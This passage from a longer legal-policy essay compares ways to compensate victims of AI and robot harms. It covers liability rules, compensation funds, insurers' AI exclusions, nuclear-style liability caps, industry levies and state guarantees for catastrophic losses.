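The replacement fund looks best, but its advantage in the third row comes from the injury table, which a legislature could also attach to strict liability. Bertolini and Episcopo themselves suggested that the law may need to release claimants from proving the causal link and let the producer or operator contest it. One strictly liable operator, an injury table and a residual fund would pay the family in the same three rows. The operator or its insurer would still bear the cost whenever it could pay, which preserves more of the incentive to take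 care. The difficulty of proof is therefore a good reason to ease the rules of proof and have a single defendant, but a weak reason to abolish the right to sue. A replacement fund needs a different justification, and the best candidate is the cost of litigating small claims.

### Wagner's worry about hidden caps

Wagner sees the manufacturer as the natural defendant and would leave most users under ordinary fault rules. His 2018 post on Oxford Law Blogs also considered the "electronic person", a robot or AI system that would owe damages itself, much as a company does. It would need money to pay them, and Wagner thought requiring insurance would be more efficient than requiring that it be given its own capital. But he doubted the benefits of the arrangement, because the manufacturer and the user would not be liable for anything above the compulsory cover. If the robot had €1 million of insurance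 and caused €3 million of harm, its victims would receive a third of their losses and the manufacturer would pay nothing more. Wagner thought legislators who wanted such a cap should debate it openly and impose it directly.

In a 2020 study, Bertolini saw more use for electronic persons. Where many firms contribute to one service, such as automated trading or financial advice, they could hold shares in a legal entity that compensates victims, and bear the losses in proportion to their shares. This would work much like a small fund with a levy based on ownership. Victims would not have to work out which firm to sue, but the entity would need enough money to compensate them, and Wagner's objection applies fully to it. The objection also applies to any replacement fund that limits its payments, since victims would lose the right to recover the rest from the manufacturer.

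Wagner's scepticism about electronic persons and his defence of fault rules for users both applied to robots sold as a closed package. The bionic arm may not be such a package, because one firm makes it, another may maintain it and a third adapts the car. The case for a single entity that pays first is much stronger for such a mixed system.

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a commentary on the European Parliament's 2020 draft, Wagner accepted compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems but doubted that they needed a special liability rule. He proposed no fund in either text. Under his approach, the family would have to claim against the manufacturer, which would require proof that the arm failed.

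### Funds for particular gaps

In *Compensation at the Crossroads* (2019), the American law professor Tracy Pearl proposed a fund to compensate victims of crashes involving fully self-driving cars. The fund would largely replace lawsuits against the manufacturers, and a charge on the cars would finance the payments. Pearl drew on the vaccine programme for her proposal.

Eligibility is simpler here than for the bionic arm, because a fully self-driving car has no human driver whose mistake could explain the crash. But people will still drive other cars, and one of them might run a red light and hit a self-driving car. If the fund pays for every collision that involves a self-driving car, its levy raises the price of safer cars to pay for human drivers' mistakes. If it pays only where the self-driving car caused the collision, somebody still has to investigate the cause, though the car's sensors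 should make this easier than in most accidents.

Olivia Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi concentrate on unforeseeable harm. Many legal systems limit liability to foreseeable harm, so an AI system that behaves in a wholly unexpected way may leave its victim without a claim. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (2021) therefore proposes guarantee schemes modelled on those in financial regulation, where a fund repays depositors if their bank fails. The schemes would supplement liability by paying claims that are impossible or extremely hard to win in court, and industry would at least partly fund them.

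The difficulty is deciding which claims belong to the scheme and which to the courts. A company facing a large claim would have a strong incentive to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because the whole industry would then pay instead. Victims might have to lose a lawsuit before they could show that they qualified for the scheme. Its administrators could avoid this by paying victims first and then suing any company they thought liable, but they would need the expertise and the will to do so. Strict liability that does not depend on foreseeability would also cover some unforeseeable harm without a fund.

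Herbert Zech, a German law professor, argued in 2020 that strict liability could be useful for steering technology under uncertainty, while knowledge of learning systems and of how to explain their behaviour was still developing. In his article *Liability for AI: public policy considerations* (2021), he suggested that social insurance might replace it if connected systems became so entangled that nobody could attribute a risk to a particular company. Germany already has a similar system for accidents at work, in which employers pay contributions, injured workers claim from a public insurer, and workers generally cannot sue their employer.

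This scheme replaces liability only conditionally, and the condition is sensible because liability cannot reward the company that controls a risk if nobody can identify that company. But companies influence how easy their systems are to trace. If a tangled design moves the cost of accidents to social insurance, a company that spends money on good logs and clear boundaries between components makes itself easier to sue. The scheme would need to require such records, or charge more to companies that do not keep them.

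### The option in EU law

Article 8(5) of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive allows a residual fund. If victims get no compensation because no company can be held liable under the directive, or because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, member states may use an existing compensation scheme for the sector or create a new one, "preferably not funded by public revenues". That wording favours a levy on industry over the public spending that Bertolini and Episcopo defended for some technologies, but it does not rule out public funding.

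The clause is broader than finding 34 because it does not require the victim to have a valid claim against anyone. Suppose the arm had a defect that nobody could have discovered when the manufacturer sold it, and national law keeps the defence for such defects. The manufacturer would owe nothing, but a national scheme could still pay the family. A government could therefore protect manufacturers from liability for undiscoverable defects without leaving victims to bear the loss.

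The clause still concerns only damage from a defective product. It would not help the family if the arm worked properly, or if they could not show that it had failed even under the directive's easier rules of proof. The directive also leaves each member state to decide whether to have a scheme, how much it pays and who finances it, so families with the same loss could receive different amounts in different member states.

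## When does insurance fail, and could a fund pay for a catastrophe?

An insurer can pay for thousands of broken hips or fatal crashes, provided they don't all happen at once. To set a premium, it needs data on past losses, many independent risks, and a limit on what it might have to pay. An insurer covering harm from a widely used AI model may lack all three.

### One model, thousands of claims

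Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 delivery robots, each with a 0.1% chance a year of causing a €300,000 injury. It expects ten injuries a year, costing €3 million. If the injuries are independent, there will be more than 20 in a year only about once in 600 years, so €6 million would almost always cover a year's claims.

Suppose instead that all the robots run the same model, and that the only danger is a faulty update that makes every robot injure someone. If the chance of such an update is 0.1% a year, the expected cost is still €3 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in almost every year and €3 billion in the year of a faulty update, and it would need 1,000 years to collect that sum from premiums of €3 million a year. Real fleets fall between these extremes.

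Insurers can learn little from past claims about an event as rare as a catastrophe, and the next version of an AI model may have different faults. A limit on each policy also does not cap the insurer's total loss. If the same model runs in delivery robots, hospital software and accounting tools, one fault can trigger thousands of policies in lines of business that the insurer had treated as unrelated.

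Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's misfiring AI agent, but not a failure further up the supply chain that caused a thousand losses at once. If each of those losses came to $400 million, the total would be $400 billion.

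Insurers can spread some of this risk by limiting how many of their customers depend on one model, or by buying insurance from reinsurers. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, also points to catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds bring in more capital, but reinsurers and investors also want to know how likely the disaster is.

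### What insurers covered and excluded in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, three large American insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, were asking regulators for permission to restrict their cover for AI, as TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025) reported. WR Berkley proposed the broadest exclusion, which would apply to any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately but wanted the option.

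Other insurers offered partial cover. QBE extended limited cover to fines under the EU's AI Act, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling protection against financial losses from AI in 2025. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but excluded "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure affects many clients. Under such an exclusion, the insurer covers independent accidents, which it can price, while its customers and their victims bear the losses from a shared failure.

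*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November 2026, AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Many policies didn't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market in which this silence could lead to disputes over claims. Erin Kenneally, quoted in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), thinks insurers are removing AI cover faster than they are adding it. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in that view, though the other reports also suggest this.

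A broad exclusion could matter as much to the pedestrian with the broken hip as the liability rule does. If the delivery company's policy excludes every claim involving AI, the company is uninsured for the accident its robots are most likely to cause. A compulsory insurance law could forbid such exclusions, but it could not easily force an insurer to sell a policy without them.

### When a duty to insure becomes a ban

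In 2019, the New Technologies Formation, the half of the European Commission's expert group that studied AI, found that compulsory insurance becomes more suitable as harm becomes more frequent or severe and as operators become less able to pay for the harm themselves (Finding 33). But it warned against requiring insurance automatically, because if operators must show proof of insurance and no insurer will sell it, the law in effect bans the technology.

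To reduce the problem, the group suggested capping liability, which would give insurers a known maximum, and letting companies meet the duty with other financial security, such as a bank guarantee. International conventions on nuclear liability already accept alternatives to insurance. Shipowners insure one another through mutual associations, and BP had no outside insurance for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill but could still pay for enormous damage.

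BP's example is of little use to a start-up. A regulator that accepts self-insurance also has to check that the money will still be there after an accident. Mutual associations are more promising for AI because their members understand the technology and can inspect one another. But if every member uses the same model, a single failure could bankrupt the association along with its members.

The case for requiring a company to insure depends on how large a loss it could cause compared with its assets. The European Parliament's 2020 draft required insurance for every high-risk system, even if the operator could afford to pay for any harm the system was likely to cause. The expert group cited a 2006 article by Michael Faure, a scholar of law and economics, who observed that lawyers tend to see liability insurance as protection for victims, while economists also see it as a way to correct weak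 deterrence.

### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they risk

Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, uses the economist Steven Shavell's model of a judgment-proof company to explain this weak deterrence. Let *h* be the harm from an accident, *x* the company's spending on care, and *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending. A company that can pay for the harm in full chooses *x* to minimise *x + p(x)h*. If the company has assets of only *y*, which is less than *h*, it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. Each reduction in risk then saves the company less, so it spends too little on care.

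Suppose an AI developer has €2 billion and its model could cause a €100 billion loss. Safety work costing €50 million a year would cut the annual chance of this from 0.2% to 0.1%. The work would reduce expected harm by €100 million a year, twice its cost. But it would save the developer only €2 million a year in expected damages, because the developer can't pay more than the €2 billion it has, so strict liability alone will not make it do the work. A developer with a high stock market value has more to lose, although its shares may be worth little by the time the victims win in court.

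In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), the independent researcher Cristian Trout proposes liability rules modeled on those for nuclear power. Developers of the most advanced AI models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and it would have to hold insurance.

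Trout argues that insurance would also correct for companies' optimism. The companies that move fastest are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay now for an uncertain future loss. Making liability exclusive keeps premiums lower because insurers don't have to set aside money for the same event under several companies' policies. Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter regulation. Competing insurers often avoid such work because their rivals would benefit too, but Trout thinks catastrophic AI risks are so large that insurers would have to pool their money, which would remove the competition.

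Trout argues that a cap on liability need not make a company careless, because the company's assets already limit what it can pay. A cap well above those assets, backed by insurance, therefore increases the money at stake. That is right, but in the example a cap of €20 billion would still be too low. Even if the premium followed the risk perfectly, the safety work would save the developer €20 million a year, less than half its cost. The cap would have to exceed €50 billion for the savings to outweigh the cost. Trout thinks that raising a cap far above about $200 billion would reduce AI activity without increasing care.

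Nuclear law makes the plant's operator exclusively liable, whereas Trout would make the developer exclusively liable for AI systems that other companies may run. Those companies would then have little reason under liability law to take precautions. But making downstream companies liable also has a problem, according to Tran, because many are small firms that could not absorb a catastrophic loss.

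### How America pays for a nuclear accident

Most of these proposals take the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as their precedent. The figures below apply to a single accident and come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025).

| Source of money | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance bought for the site where the accident happens | $500 million | $0.5 billion |
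| Payments collected after the accident for all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million each | About $15 billion | About $15.5 billion |
| A surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor | About $0.75 billion | About $16.3 billion |
| Further relief, if Congress decides that it is needed | No fixed amount | Unknown |

After a $100 billion accident, victims could count on recovering about 16% of their losses. Compensation for the rest would depend on Congress, which has promised to consider further relief but not to pay a particular sum.

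Ordinary insurance supplies only a small part of the money guaranteed for a nuclear accident. Almost all of it comes from other reactor owners, who pay only after an accident. The average site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for its $500 million of insurance cover in 2025. Trout's figure of $200 billion is 400 times that cover, so the nuclear precedent doesn't show that insurers could supply anything close to it.

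Those later payments work like a flat levy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that any damages above the site's own insurance are split equally among all reactors of at least 100 megawatts. A well-run plant therefore pays as much as a badly run one, but each owner also has a reason to watch the others. Trout writes that the industry set up an institute that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

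This may be harder to achieve in AI. Developers guard their methods from one another, and only a few companies build the most advanced models. If ten developers shared a €100 billion loss equally, each would owe €10 billion, and the same event might already have destroyed customers' trust in all of them.

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 tested only the insurance layer. Insurers had $140 million available and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, but the last litigation did not end until 2003. The accident is good evidence that the scheme can deliver money quickly, but it doesn't show how the scheme would cope with losses many times larger.

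### Saving in advance, collecting afterwards or asking the state

A compensation fund can pay for accidents that no insurer will cover, which is why Bertolini once favoured funds for some new technologies. But the fund must first collect the money. If the AI sector in Europe had revenue of €200 billion a year, a 1% levy would raise €2 billion a year, and saving for a €100 billion loss would take 50 years. If the annual chance of that loss were 1%, there would be a 39% chance of it happening before the fund was full.

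More favorable assumptions shorten the wait. The fund needs about 31 years with 3% interest, or about 19 years with no interest but revenue growing by 10% a year. The possible loss would probably grow too as more people came to depend on AI.

The fund could instead collect money from companies after the disaster, as the nuclear scheme does. Raising €100 billion over ten years would take a levy of 5% of revenue. Nobody has to estimate the loss beforehand, but victims must wait for compensation unless the fund can borrow. The company that caused the disaster may be bankrupt by then, so its competitors pay, including some that entered the market later. Companies could also leave the market to avoid the levy, or move to a country without one.

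A state can borrow the full €100 billion at once, which is about €220 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. The state could charge AI companies for the guarantee. At an annual risk of 1%, the expected cost would be €1 billion a year, or 0.5% of revenue. If the state charges nothing, it subsidises the companies.

| Method | Money ready if a €100 billion loss comes after ten years | Who bears the loss |
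|---|---|---|
| Saving in advance through a 1% levy | €20 billion, ignoring interest and growth | Companies that paid the levy and their customers bear €20 billion, and victims bear the rest |
| Collecting afterwards through a 5% levy for ten years | None, unless the fund borrows | Companies still in the market and their customers |
| State guarantee | €100 billion | Taxpayers, apart from any fees that companies have paid |

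A risk-rated levy could make a developer careful even while the fund was far too small to pay for a catastrophe, an advantage of saving in advance that the table does not show. Kovac cites Shavell's example of a firm with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The firm could pay only a tenth of the damage after an accident, but it can easily pay the expected harm of $10,000 beforehand. Similarly, the €2 billion developer could pay an annual levy of €200 million, the expected harm at a 0.2% risk. If the safety work halved its levy, the developer would spend €50 million to save €100 million. However, setting the levy requires an estimate of the risk, which is difficult to make.

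Tran objects that state guarantees leave companies with the profits and the public with the losses. AI is largely a commercial business, which makes public support harder to justify than it is for vaccines in a pandemic. Tran sees a stronger case for guarantees where the government helps create the risk, for example by deploying the system itself. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, would go further. It proposes that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop on the Price-Anderson model for catastrophic losses that strike many companies at once. That seems reasonable if the industry pays first and the state charges for its guarantee, since governments will face pressure to help after a disaster whether or not they have charged for one.

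A national fund might also exclude victims abroad, so people in Kenya and France injured by an American model might receive nothing from a fund financed by American companies. Tran points out that the two main nuclear liability conventions operated separately until the late 1980s, so victims in a country that belonged to one did not automatically receive compensation for an accident in a country that belonged to the other. Countries negotiating an AI treaty would also have to decide which company is liable and how much cover poorer countries can afford. Tran doubts that rival powers will agree on this soon, and offers design principles instead of a finished scheme.

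### When there is too little money, or money cannot help

When losses exceed the money available, someone must ration the payments. The European Parliament's 2020 draft set a shared cap of €2 million, so 20 people injured in one event, each with a loss of €300,000, would have received €100,000 apiece. The draft's preamble justified the low cap on the ground that it concerned harm to a single person, but Article 5 applied the same cap to all the victims together.

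Wagner's 2021 commentary on the draft contrasted its €2 million cap with the €10 million cap in German law for deaths and injuries caused by automated driving. Under the German cap, all 20 people would have received their full €300,000. That cap would still be too low for a larger disaster, but the comparison shows that a cap can be higher than the Parliament's and still be insurable.

Compensation funds for oil spills have had to ration payments. Kovac notes a 2018 suggestion by Giuffrida and colleagues that an AI fund could follow the international oil pollution funds, which collect contributions from companies that receive oil by sea. When the tanker *Prestige* broke up off the coast of Spain in November 2002, the compensation available from the shipowner's insurer and the fund together came to about €172 million, and the expected claims were several times higher. In May 2003 the fund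 therefore decided to begin by paying only 15% of each claimant's assessed loss. Such rationing is hard to avoid, because a fund that pays early claimants in full may have nothing left for later ones.

For some harms, more money would not solve the problem. Compensation for a death goes to people other than the victim, and it can be small. Under the 2020 draft, an operator that killed someone instantly would have owed the funeral costs and maintenance for any dependants, so if the victim had no dependants, it would have owed little more than the funeral costs. Money also cannot restore a lost language or a society's trust in its sources of information. If a catastrophe destroyed the courts, the insurers and most of the population, nobody would be left to pay compensation to the few survivors.

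Kovac concludes that such hazards call mainly for safety regulation in advance, and Trout agrees that insurance cannot fully replace regulation. Trout's proposal covers near misses, which could reveal a danger before the irreparable event. But a developer owes damages only for harm that has happened, so if a near miss injures nobody, the pressure to change must come from a regulator or from an insurer that raises the premium.
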